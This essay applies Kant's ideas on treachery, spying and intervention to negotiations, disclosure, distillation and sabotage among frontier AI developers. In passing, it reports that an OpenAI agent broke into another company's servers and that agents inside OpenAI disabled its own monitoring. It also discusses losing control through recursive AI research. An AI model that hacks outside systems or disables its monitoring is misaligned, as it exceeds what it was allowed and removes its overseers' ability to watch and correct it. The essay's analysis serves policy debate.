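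Korsgaard's model supports the same conclusion, because the laws of war from which she borrows already contain the sixth article. They allow a state to use force against an enemy, which the ideal forbids, but not to fake a surrender. She also notes that Kant thought lying worse than coercion, and suggests that kicking the murderer off the porch would be "cleaner" than lying to him. For a company, the nearest equivalent to kicking him off the porch is exposing the rival's lie.

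### A stronger model in reserve

Suppose a laboratory and a rival are negotiating a joint limit on how capable their models may be. The proposed limit is 70 on a scale they have agreed on. The laboratory's best public model scores 60, but it has an unreleased model that scores 80. The rival's best model scores 65. The rival, a regulator and an outside evaluator each ask the laboratory how strong its best model is.

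| Answer | To the rival | To the regulator | To the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence: "We don't discuss unreleased models" | Permissible until the laboratory signs | Permissible only if no law requires an answer | Permissible only outside the agreed scope, and if the evaluator may report the gap |
| Vagueness: "We have something stronger" | Permissible until the laboratory signs | Not enough if a decision depends on the figure | Not enough for anything under assessment |
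| Understatement: "Our best model scores 60" | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Overstatement: "We have a model that scores 95" | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

Understating the score is the most dangerous answer. The rival would agree to stop at 70, believing both sides were below it, and the laboratory would sign a limit it had already passed. The laboratory would then stay at least ten points ahead for as long as the rival kept its word. It couldn't announce a policy of understating its models in negotiations, because no rival would then sign anything without an inspection. Saying "our best public model scores 60" is literally true but no better, since the question was about the laboratory's best model and the laboratory chose its words to create the same false belief.

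A policy of silence easily passes the publicity test, and many companies announce one. But silence misleads once the laboratory signs an agreement, because accepting a limit of 70 lets the other party assume that the laboratory hasn't already passed it. Before signing, the laboratory must therefore disclose where it stands relative to the limit or admit that it won't.

A laboratory might overstate its lead to convince a rival that racing is hopeless, but the rival might instead cut its safety testing to catch up with a model that doesn't exist. On Korsgaard's reading of Kant, someone who tells the truth leaves others to decide for themselves, while a liar makes the decision for them and so becomes responsible for what follows. The laboratory would share the blame for the skipped tests. Boasting in an advertisement is less serious because readers discount it, but they have no reason to discount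 a precise score.

The regulator deserves a fuller answer than the rival because it acts for the people a dangerous model could harm, and because the laboratory can give it the figure in confidence. Deceiving the evaluator is worse in one respect than deceiving the rival, because other people rely on the evaluator's reports and the laboratory would be using an honest person to pass on its lie.

The companies can also avoid this problem by having an honest evaluator measure both companies' best models and tell each side only whether the other scores below 70. This protects the laboratory's secrets fairly well, and it works even if the rival lies about its own score.

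OpenAI and Anthropic were in a similar position at the end of 2026. On November 22, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before later training teaches it to be useful. He conceded that the figures would help competitors, but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. He also proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Twelve days later, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own curve, "responding in kind". 财联社's *Anthropic：已就前沿模型发展节奏问题与OpenAI进行了交流* (2026), a Chinese wire report, adds that the two companies had discussed the pace of frontier model development.

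Both sets of charts included models the public couldn't use. A Chinese-language analysis, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), counts three from Anthropic, dated August, September and November, and notes that the last scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. The charts leave out most of what these models can do. But they gave rivals, regulators and evaluators the same information at the same time, and nobody who has seen them will assume that the public models are the strongest.

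### Scores that mislead without being false

In April 2025 Meta announced that its Llama 4 Maverick model ranked second on LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, and the version it released ranked far lower. The announcement mentioned the experimental version, but LMArena said Meta should have made the customisation clearer, and LMArena tightened its rules. Meta denied training its models on test questions. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit". If Meta had told LMArena plainly that it would enter one model and release another, LMArena would probably have refused the entry or labelled it.

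The dispute over OpenAI's o3 model is less clear. In December 2024 OpenAI reported that o3 had solved about 25 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI, the research group that runs the test, got only about 10 per cent from the version released in April 2025. Both results can be right, because the released model was a different version and OpenAI had said in December that the higher score took a great deal of computing time. But until the December announcement, OpenAI had kept quiet about having paid for the test and having access to most of the problems. Readers would have wanted to know this, though it doesn't make the score false.

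Such disputes affect more than marketing. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy points out that commitments that take effect at a certain level of model capability depend on accurate evaluations.

Pretraining loss could cause the same problem. Developers divide text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and usually report the average loss per token. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 700. If the first company divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the second into 1,250, they would report losses of 0.70 and 0.56 per token. Lower loss means a stronger model, so if the limit were 0.60, only the second company would seem to have broken it.

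Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, warns that differences in tokenization are a real problem, because Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Under an agreement that carelessly measured capability by loss per token, a company could switch to longer tokens and appear weaker without reporting any false numbers. Doing so to get around a limit would be treachery, since the other parties would be relying on the agreed meaning of the number. Negotiators can prevent this particular trick by measuring loss per character on a shared text.

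But Kaplan notes that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to write code and solve problems. A company could therefore report its loss honestly and still have a much more capable model than the figure suggests.

Publishing imperfect figures is better than publishing none. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, used OpenAI's published record to calculate that the loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous years. However, OpenAI had measured the loss on text from its own codebase, so outsiders can't easily check the figures.

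### Leaving a mistaken estimate uncorrected

Companies also keep secret their training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Outsiders have to estimate it, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) acknowledges that it has limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic announced that the usual estimates for its models were too high. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

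The error mattered because California's main AI safety law, SB 53, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. McCandlish said that a rule based on this number alone could miss strong models. Anthropic had called the number a starting point when it supported the law, and since June 2026 it had recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers.

The evidence only weakly supports the suspicion that Anthropic backed a threshold that it knew would spare many of its own models. Willison (2025) reproduces a note from a writer whom Anthropic contacted in March 2025 to say that its Sonnet 3.7 model was not a 10²⁶ model, "though future models will be much bigger". If the company believed that, it expected to cross the threshold. McCandlish also said that the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most other developers.

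Still, the long silence had a drawback. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, worries that small, unmonitored clusters of chips could soon produce dangerous models, which would undermine agreements that rely on counting data centres. Another commenter replied that Anthropic's statement covers only "most" of the models it released that year, so its strongest may have used more. A regulator would need to know how much the strongest models used, and Anthropic's wording leaves that unclear.

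A company doesn't have to correct rivals who guess wrongly about its models, but it must correct legislators if it is advising them on the law and knows they are relying on the wrong guess. It can give them the correct figures in confidence, and it shouldn't wait until it suits the company to publish them.

### What evaluators may publish

Anthropic specified in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that the outside evaluators it promised in September would have access comparable to its internal risk teams' access. By mid-October, six METR staff had such access. Anthropic said it couldn't veto their reports but could require narrow redactions. OpenAI's assessors, from four organisations, also publish independently, although OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays.

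METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from early November, shows how much a company can withhold under terms like these. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said the information could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its overall conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on them.

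These redactions are silence, not deception, because readers know that something is missing and who removed it. Anthropic's reason for them also passes the publicity test, since Anthropic gave it openly. But a rival that wants to know whether Anthropic is keeping an agreement would have to rely on METR's judgment without seeing the most important evidence. The rival might reasonably do so if it had a say in choosing the evaluator, or if METR had similar access to both companies. The arrangement would become deceptive if a company could hide that it had made redactions, or could remove a conclusion and leave the impression that the evaluator had found nothing.

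### What California requires

SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes part of this a legal duty. Frontier developers may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Those with annual revenue above $500 million also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their published safety frameworks. The law excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Companies may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is very little for a frontier developer.

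The law allows the laboratory to stay silent toward its rival about an unreleased model. A regulator may still learn something about the model, because large developers must send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. A false claim that the public model is the strongest would break the law only if it misled people about catastrophic risk, and a false test score might not break it. The law also defines a frontier model by the 10²⁶ threshold, so this particular ban probably does not cover false statements about the dangers of a model below that threshold, however capable the model is.

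Other laws fill some of the gaps. Lying to a federal agency about a matter within its jurisdiction can be a crime, and companies that sell shares may not mislead investors on important points. None of these laws gives rival developers a general right to the truth, so the duty not to deceive them in negotiations rests mainly on the ethical argument.

In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI after one of its AI agents broke into another company's servers, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). Bonta alleges that OpenAI's promises about safety and security are deceptive and that its practices are a public nuisance. OpenAI replies that the state is singling it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified, and that it has been open about the incident.

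The allegations remain unproven, and a company can fail to keep a promise it made honestly. The complaint also cites some of OpenAI's own disclosures, including its October report that agents inside the company had been able to disable its monitoring. These disclosures are fair evidence about the danger, but if developers learn that honest reports of bad news end up in lawsuits against them, they will be tempted to publish fewer. Courts can reduce that temptation by treating a company that promptly reported a failure much more leniently than one that concealed it.

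## Spying on rivals, copying their models and recruiting their insiders

A developer that doubts what a rival publishes can investigate for itself. It can read the rival's papers, test its products and count its data centres from satellite pictures, and nobody has much ground to object. It can also pay an insider to talk, or open accounts under false names to get what the rival would refuse to sell it. Kant condemned spying, but his remarks are short and leave some doubt about how much he meant to forbid.

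### What Kant says about spies

Spying isn't on the sixth article's list of forbidden acts, though the list ends with "etc." Kant mentions spies only at the end of his explanation, where he argues that such practices don't stay within the limits of war for long. He adds that the use of spies exploits only other people's dishonesty, which nobody can eliminate completely.

The German sentence in Kant's *Zum ewigen Frieden* allows two readings. Spying may be his example of a wartime practice that states carry over into peace. Or he may be contrasting spying, which more or less stays within the limits of war, with practices such as poisoning, which would not. Ian Johnston's English translation, *On Perpetual Peace* (2012), has "as we see from the use of spies", which gives the first reading. That reading also fits the history, since rulers in Kant's day kept spies in peacetime. But the second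 makes better sense of the word "only", which sounds like a partial excuse.

Section 57 of the *Doctrine of Right* is firmer but oddly narrow. It forbids a state to use even foreigners as assassins or poisoners, but its ban on spying mentions only the state's own subjects. Taken literally, it would allow a state to hire a foreigner as a spy. But hiring an enemy subject probably counts as inciting treason, so the gap mostly concerns people from neutral countries.

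If spying does fall under the sixth article, the ban is strict, while international law is much looser. *The Legality of International Espionage* argues that no treaty prohibits states from spying on each other, even in peacetime, with an exception for diplomats. Müller and Siebenrock (2026), in *The Place of Espionage in International Law*, note that writers often describe espionage as both lawful and unlawful. This uncertainty doesn't help companies, because domestic law forbids them to steal trade secrets or break into computers.

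### Self-defence and the need to know

Few scholars have examined these remarks, but Juan Espíndola and Jorge Omar Rodríguez Ramírez do so at length in "Kant's Spies" (*Kant-Studien* 116, no. 2, 2025). Toni Erskine had earlier traced the ban to Kant's ethics, because spying usually involves deception, which nobody could make into a rule for everyone and to which its victim can't consent. Erskine treated the damage to trust as a secondary reason, while Espíndola and Rodríguez Ramírez think it is perhaps the main one. Kant wants states to settle their disputes by law instead of force. If every state spied whenever it saw no other way to protect itself, none could count on the others to keep a promise to settle disputes by law.

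They add that spying fails the publicity test because secrecy is essential to it. This seems too quick, because a policy of employing spies can be public even though each spy must work in secret. Many governments openly maintain intelligence agencies that still manage to collect secrets. In this respect spying is more like camouflage than a false surrender, so the case against it has to rest on trust or on what spying does to the people involved.

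Espíndola and Rodríguez Ramírez first make the best case for the ban, then criticise it from inside Kant's own theory. Kant gives states a right to defend themselves. But a state can't tell whether its neighbour is arming for an attack without spying, so it can't promise to spy only when it is under threat. The two conclude that Kant's theory gives grounds to condemn only some kinds of spying.

They suspect Kant had a particularly ugly kind of spying in mind. In a military manual of 1748, Frederick the Great advised a commander who had no other source of news to pick a well-off citizen in hostile territory and send him into the enemy camp with a spy disguised as his servant. If the spy didn't come back, the citizen's wife and children would be beaten and his house burned. Frederick wrote that he had done this himself and it worked.

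The article separates acceptable from unacceptable methods using the philosopher Cécile Fabre's distinction between protective deception, which guards one's own secrets or frustrates an enemy's plan, and acquisitive deception, which obtains the enemy's secrets. The Allies practiced protective deception during the Second World War when they used a double agent to persuade the Germans to shorten the range of the missiles they were firing at London, which spared part of the city. Fabre's example of acquisitive deception is an agent who joins an enemy commander's household and gathers information about his innocent family along the way.

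The Kantian argument for allowing the first kind comes from the philosopher Seana Shiffrin. She argues that you may lie to a murderer about where his victim is hiding, because he needs that information only for the murder. But if he is desperate for water, you may not lie to him to keep him from a well, even if the lie would save the victim, because he needs water as any human being does and he might still reform.

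This distinction helps the argument less than it seems to. The self-defence argument was that states need to find things out, and doing so by deceit is acquisitive. Kant, as Shiffrin reads him, most clearly allows deception that hides things. The London case is also hard to reconcile with Kant's text, because a double agent who feeds the enemy false information is spreading false reports, which section 57 also forbids.

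Kant could also accept that states need information and still deny them this way of getting it, because his right of defence doesn't cover every means. A state can watch a frontier, question travellers and read newspapers, and a modern one can use satellites, without persuading anybody to betray anyone. These sources may not be enough in particular cases, but that doesn't show that his theory contradicts itself.

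Fabre's position is more permissive than Kant's. All Souls College, Oxford, summarises it as the view that spying is justified only so far as it protects individuals from violations of their fundamental rights. Her definition also concerns information that a state thinks it needs for its foreign policy, according to the review of *Spying Through a Glass Darkly* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. A laboratory that steals a competitor's training methods to win customers meets neither condition. One that suspects a competitor of building something lethal has a better claim, but it could take its suspicion to a government, which has lawful powers to investigate and does not sell a competing product.

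### Spying as a support for treaties

"Kant's Spies" also argues that Kant was wrong about the effects of spying, which can provide assurance where trust is missing. A government that suspects the other side of misrepresenting its arsenal may refuse to open talks, and good intelligence can remove that obstacle. Later, intelligence can supplement the official checks, which never catch everything.

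The article's main example is the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks between the United States and the Soviet Union, which produced the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which protected each side's monitoring. Its second example is George Blake, a British intelligence officer who secretly worked for the Soviets. He told them that the British were about to tap telephone lines in the Soviet-controlled part of Berlin, so the Soviets knew about the tap when the British began listening. According to the article, this assured each side that the other was not about to attack.

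Neither example quite supports secret spying. The two governments in the arms talks had accepted the monitoring in writing, and satellites could do it without anyone betraying their country, so it was closer to inspection. In Berlin, the reassurance was a lucky accident. Blake may have steadied relations, but he also gave the Soviets the names of Western agents, which is what the sixth article forbids.

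The criticism does succeed against Kant's prediction of a war of extermination, because the United States and the Soviet Union spied on each other for four decades and still signed treaties that both largely kept.

Espíndola and Rodríguez Ramírez ask why Kant's ban on spying is strict when he lets a ruler keep an inherited state for a while. They draw on Elisabeth Ellis, who argues that Kant's politics is largely about provisional rights, which let an unjust arrangement stand for now if it doesn't block the way to a lawful one. Spying might likewise be tolerable until states have institutions they can trust.

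Kant's permissive law doesn't allow new acts of spying. According to *Kant on Permissive Law*, the acts it covers are not harmless in themselves and would be forbidden without the conditions the law sets. The prince who keeps his inherited duchy may not take more in the meantime, and every act of spying takes something new. By the same rule, a state might be allowed time to wind up an existing network of agents, but it could not recruit another.

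### Watching in secret and agreed inspection

In the earlier model of trust, verification lowered both developers' thresholds from 2/3 to 1/2. Suppose only one of them has a spy in the other's offices. The developer with the spy now has a threshold of 1/2, while its rival's stays at 2/3. If each is 60 per cent confident in the other, the one with the spy holds back and the other races. The spy then reports that the rival is racing, and the developer that held back soon races too.

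Agreed inspection lowers the threshold for both developers at once, and each knows the other's has dropped. It also produces evidence they can use. A developer that learns of cheating from a spy can't prove it without exposing the spy, so its accusation sounds like any other from a competitor. Inspection also helps an honest developer, because the inspector's report can clear it, while a rival whose spy finds no cheating keeps that to itself.

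Spies have one advantage over inspectors, in that they may find an undeclared data centre. Inspectors could match this only partly, if they had the right to visit undeclared sites at short notice and to see records of chip sales and electricity use. Governments are unlikely to give up spying before inspectors have these rights, and may not do so afterwards. This is a reason for governments to keep their intelligence services, but it doesn't justify laboratories setting up their own.

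### False accounts and copied models

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that the companies had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

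| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What the questions were after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and censorship-safe replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents |

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers that ran large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. DeepSeek, the best known of the three companies, accounted for only about 1 per cent of the exchanges.

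Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, account data and, in Moonshot's case, details that matched the public profiles of senior staff. Outsiders can't check most of this, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and wants tighter controls on chip sales to them. But Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* says OpenAI told a congressional committee in the same month that DeepSeek's employees had written code to get around OpenAI's restrictions, and that Google reported similar attempts against Gemini. The claim of disguised access therefore seems fairly well supported.

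Much less is known about how far the copying helped, which Just Security concedes is hard to measure from outside. On September 8 several US agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models, and Anthropic has attributed such campaigns to seven laboratories. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* notes that these disclosures don't measure distillation's role in Chinese AI as a whole. In July, American officials charged that Moonshot's Kimi K3 model rested on stolen intellectual property. Researchers replied that evidence was lacking, and some pointed to the model's technical innovations, according to Shen (2026) in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*. Ruberry (2026) reports in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* that OpenAI made its own accusation against Moonshot at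 the end of September.

*Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) covers the February charge but includes no response from the three companies. China's Ministry of Commerce responded to the September advisory, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. The ministry called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. It also accused Washington of a double standard and promised countermeasures.

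The ministry is right about the technique, and Anthropic agrees that distillation is "widely used and legitimate". Studying what a rival's product does is ordinary competition. A company that subscribed under its own name and then trained on the answers against the seller's terms would be breaking a contract, and a court could deal with that. The false accounts make the alleged conduct worse, because whoever opens one pretends to accept terms while intending to break them. The practice would also fail if announced, because the seller would look for the accounts and close them.

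It exploits a seller's trust in its customers, not a rival's trust in an offer to stop, so it still isn't the worst sort of treachery. But it is uncomfortably similar to soldiers dressing as civilians. Anthropic says the most commonly exploited routes were accounts for education, security research and start-ups. Because people posed as these users, it has tightened its checks on all three groups, and real students and security researchers now have to prove who they are.

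Many people had little sympathy for Anthropic's complaint. In September 2025 the company had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries, and Musk called it "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". Just Security argues that the cases differ because authors can sue an American company in American courts, while the Chinese laboratories used deliberate fraud and are mostly beyond those courts' reach. That is a fair point about remedies, but it doesn't lessen the authors' grievance. Kant's remark about the treacherous besieger fits better. Anthropic may have little standing to complain, but the false accounts are still wrong.

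The argument that spying is defensible because it supports treaties does not cover these campaigns either. Sixteen million exchanges about coding and tool use would give a company almost no evidence of whether Anthropic was keeping an agreement. If the charge is true, they would transfer some of Claude's abilities to a competitor.

Anthropic says that the rapid progress of these laboratories depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. If so, a halt by the American leaders would slow the Chinese laboratories as well, because they would have nothing newer to copy. To the extent that Anthropic is right about distillation, this weakens its argument that others would press on without it.

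A developer whose rival uses false accounts may close them, publish what it found and ask its government to act. Just Security recommends trade restrictions that tighten in stages, with clear conditions for lifting them and an exemption for talks on AI safety. From Kant's point of view, the exemption matters most because it lets the injured side apply strong pressure while the two can still discuss safety, on which they may one day need to agree.

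### The Navier–Stokes dispute

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, says that OpenAI took up their method after hearing of their unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says that the prompts Buckmaster had typed into its coding tool over the previous two months could not have influenced its model (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*, 2026).

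The dispute conflates several things a company might have done. Mathematicians constantly hear that someone has a promising approach, and acting on the rumour may be ungenerous but betrays nobody. Reading a customer's private prompts to get ahead of him would be a serious breach of trust, and a worse one if he is working with a competitor's employee. Training on prompts under terms the customer has accepted falls between these, especially if he never read the terms. Nothing published so far settles whether OpenAI did any of these things.

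An unproved charge of treachery can lose an innocent company enough trust to spoil a deal. With the invented numbers used earlier, an observer's trust in a company falls from 0.8 to 0.4 after a proven act of treachery and rises to 0.9 if the company is known to have refrained. If the observer can't tell which happened and thinks the two equally likely, trust falls to 0.65, just below the 2/3 needed for an agreement without verification.

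The harm seems to have been limited. Buckmaster and Alpöge published a stronger result in November, without the external force that OpenAI's solution relies on, and two weeks later Anthropic responded to OpenAI's figures on pretraining loss with its own. But anyone with an unpublished idea now has a reason to keep it out of a rival's tools. A denial alone can't weaken that reason, since a guilty company would also issue one. OpenAI could weaken it by letting an outside examiner check who had access to the prompts and whether any of them reached the model.

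### Recruiting a rival's staff

Kant's list includes incitement to treason but not spying. His remark about dishonesty suggests that he left spying off because merely using a spy takes advantage of someone already willing to deceive, whereas inciting treason makes a loyal person disloyal. The distinction is hard to apply in practice because most recruiters of spies do some of both.

For AI developers, the counterpart is to induce a rival's employee to pass on secrets while still working there, or to bring confidential files when changing jobs. This isn't permissible even if a rival does it first. If an employee turns up uninvited with stolen files, the decent course is to tell the rival, as PepsiCo did in 2006 when it received a letter offering Coca-Cola's secrets. Coca-Cola then called in the FBI.

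Open hiring is different, since an employee may leave for better pay or because of a disagreement about safety. In the summer of 2025, Meta recruited researchers from its competitors with very large offers, which worked even though they were widely known in the industry. The new employer may use a researcher's skill but must not ask for the old employer's secrets. Skill and secrets overlap, because a researcher can't forget that an expensive experiment failed and may save the new employer millions of dollars by not proposing it again. A reasonable test is whether the company would still want the person if it were sure of learning nothing that he or she had promised to keep confidential.

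Whistleblowing also breaks a confidence, but it does so to protect people in danger rather than to help a competitor. California's SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing critical risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to address it. It does not protect employees who take the same facts to another laboratory. This distinction seems right, because a regulator can act on a warning without profiting from it, while a competitor that pays for one has bought a trade secret, even if it cites safety as its reason.

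Recruiting informants would also make it harder for employees to give genuine warnings. Companies that knew their rivals were paying insiders would treat every employee who asked awkward questions about safety as a possible leaker, and would restrict access to the records a whistleblower needs. An agreement that relies partly on whistleblowers would then lose one of its checks.

The distinction is harder to keep between countries. An engineer at a Chinese laboratory who tells the American government about a secret training run may be protecting everyone, including people in China, but Chinese law could treat the disclosure as espionage. If the American government encouraged the disclosure, it would be doing roughly what Kant's article forbids. The two governments could remove the conflict by naming a joint inspectorate in their agreement and promising not to punish anyone who reports a violation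 to it. The engineer would then be helping to uphold an agreement the Chinese government had made.

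## Sabotage and forced interference in a rival's work

A government that learns of a secret training run in another country may want to stop it by force. It could damage the computers, corrupt the data or threaten the staff. Kant's fifth preliminary article would prohibit this, because it places a strict ban on forcible interference in another state's constitution or government.

Kant asks what could excuse such interference, and considers the offence that a badly run country gives to its neighbours' subjects. His readers knew this excuse, because Prussian and Austrian armies had marched into France three years earlier promising to restore the king's authority. Kant answers that a people who have suffered great evils through their own lawlessness serve as a warning to their neighbours, and that a free person who sets a bad example does not injure anyone else.

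Kant makes an exception when internal conflict splits a state in two and each part claims to be a separate state with a right to the whole. Outsiders may then help one of them, because there is no longer a single government to interfere with. But while the struggle is undecided, intervention violates the rights of a people "merely struggling with its own internal infirmity" and makes every state's independence less secure. This distinction is hard to apply in practice because a civil war in which both sides claim the whole country is usually undecided too, so an outsider who wants to intervene can nearly always say that the split has already happened.

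### What counts as a rival's own business

The article applies most directly to a national AI project, because wrecking one overrides a government's decision about its own policy. A company has no constitution in Kant's sense, but its counterpart to self-government is the authority of its owners, board and managers to decide, within the law, what to build and how. A competitor interferes by force if it takes that decision away through damage, intrusion or threats. Criticising the company, hiring its staff openly or refusing to sell to it is not forced interference, because the company can still decide for itself.

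Companies sometimes split, as OpenAI did in November 2023. Its board dismissed Sam Altman, most of the staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and for five days nobody knew who would run the company. A competitor that had broken into OpenAI's systems to help one faction couldn't have used Kant's exception for states that have split in two, because a court could have settled which directors were in charge.

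Kant's remark about bad examples covers a laboratory that overworks its staff or publishes careless research, but not one whose AI agents break into another company's servers, as OpenAI's did in 2026, because that injures someone. The hard case is a laboratory training a model it may not be able to control. It has harmed nobody yet, but if it fails to control the model, the harm will extend beyond the laboratory.

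Kant holds that a neighbour in the state of nature is a threat before he does anything, and that I may require him either to enter a legal order with me or to leave my vicinity. The same reasoning applies to a rival building a dangerous AI, but nobody can move out of the vicinity of a superintelligence, so only the demand for common rules remains. A dangerous project is therefore more than a bad example, and its owners can't dismiss outsiders' complaints as meddling. Kant's ban on treachery still protects them, because it protects enemies too.

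### Kant's two answers on striking first

Kant seems to contradict himself about whether a state may attack a neighbour that frightens it. In section 56 of the *Doctrine of Right*, he says that threats, as well as actual injury, entitle a state to go to war in the state of nature. If another state arms first, this creates a right of prevention. Even a state whose power grows alarmingly because it gains territory wrongs its weaker neighbours, and Kant calls an attack on it legitimate in the state of nature.

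Two years earlier, in the second appendix to *Perpetual Peace*, Kant had used the same Latin phrase, *potentia tremenda*, for the alarming neighbour but given the opposite answer. He asks whether weaker states may join to attack it "even without prior offense". He says that if they announced such a policy, they would bring on the evil they feared "even more quickly and certainly". The great power would strike first, and their alliance would be weak against a state that knows how to divide its enemies. Kant concludes that the policy is unjust because announcing it would defeat it.

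Orend (1999), in *Kant's Just War Theory*, narrows the gap by reading the threats in section 56 as credible and imminent. Orend argues that an imminent attack hinders a state's freedom as much as an actual one because both aim to make the state give in. On this reading, a state may forestall an invasion but may not attack a neighbour merely for being large. This rule is sensible but narrower than Kant's words, which also cover a neighbour that grows for decades without being about to invade anyone.

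Orend also thinks that *Perpetual Peace* describes where states should end up, while the *Doctrine of Right* gives more sombre ground rules for the long process of getting there. Santiago Oropeza's reading of the right to fight as a permissive law is fairly close to this view.

Kant's introduction to the example supports a third answer. He says that international right makes sense only where some lawful condition already exists, such as a free association of states that want to keep the peace. The appendix applies to states that belong to such an association or are trying to form one, while Section 56 applies to states that have none. The right to strike first then belongs to a condition that states have a duty to leave, and each use of that right makes leaving harder.

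The United States and China are somewhere between the two conditions. They have a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, but no common rules. Neither can claim the full freedom of section 56 while asking the other to negotiate.

A later passage in the appendix applies even more closely to the AI race. Kant describes a trick of false politics in which a state invents evil aims for other states, or makes claims about how likely they are to become dominant, and treats these as legal grounds for undermining peaceful neighbours. He objects that a forecast is not an offence, without saying that such forecasts are always wrong.

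### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, built a whole policy on a forecast of this kind. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The argument runs as follows:

1. A state with sole control of superintelligence could invent new weapons so fast that it might overpower everyone else, perhaps even nuclear powers.
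2. Its rivals couldn't rely on its promise not to.
3. The likeliest route is "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. This could turn a small lead into a huge one. It is also a likely way to lose control of the result, which would endanger the leader's allies as well.
4. Rivals can stop such a project, because it depends on huge, visible data centres and a fragile supply of chips.
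5. They will therefore threaten to sabotage it, and a state that expects this will hold back.

Hendrycks and his co-authors think states will sabotage one another's AI projects anyway, and propose measures to make this less dangerous. States would agree on a series of escalating responses, starting with mild ones, discuss which activities would provoke them, and accept inspections. They would also avoid fortifying their data centres so heavily that rivals took it for a bid for dominance.

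*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows how attacking a rival's AI work differs from nuclear deterrence. In the nuclear case, let π be the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy, V the value of winning, D the damage from a failed strike and I a loss the attacker suffers either way. Striking breaks even when πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0, so V must be at least (I + (1 − π)D)/π. If D is 100 and I is 1, V must be at least 102 when the chance of success is one in two, and at least 910 when it is one in ten. As retaliation becomes certain, π approaches zero and the required V grows without limit, so both sides wait.

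The paper argues that waiting isn't safe in the AI race, because the loser can't retaliate against a rival that dominates it in every field, and the loser is also ruined if the winner loses control. This is true once the rival has finished, but before then, a state that attacks a nuclear power's data centres has every reason to fear retaliation, and D is as large as ever.

### Whether the threat would work

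Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object that a threat of sabotage may not deter anyone. A state loses its programme whether it halts or is successfully attacked, so it may as well race. Suppose, for illustration, that finishing first is worth 10, having no programme is worth 0, and sabotage succeeds 80 per cent of the time. Racing is then worth 2 on average and halting 0. The threat deters only if a successful attack does the victim more than 2.5 worth of harm beyond the loss of its programme. But if halting brings a mutual halt worth 3, the state prefers to halt even without that further harm. A threat that would fail alone can therefore deter a state if the others also promise to stop.

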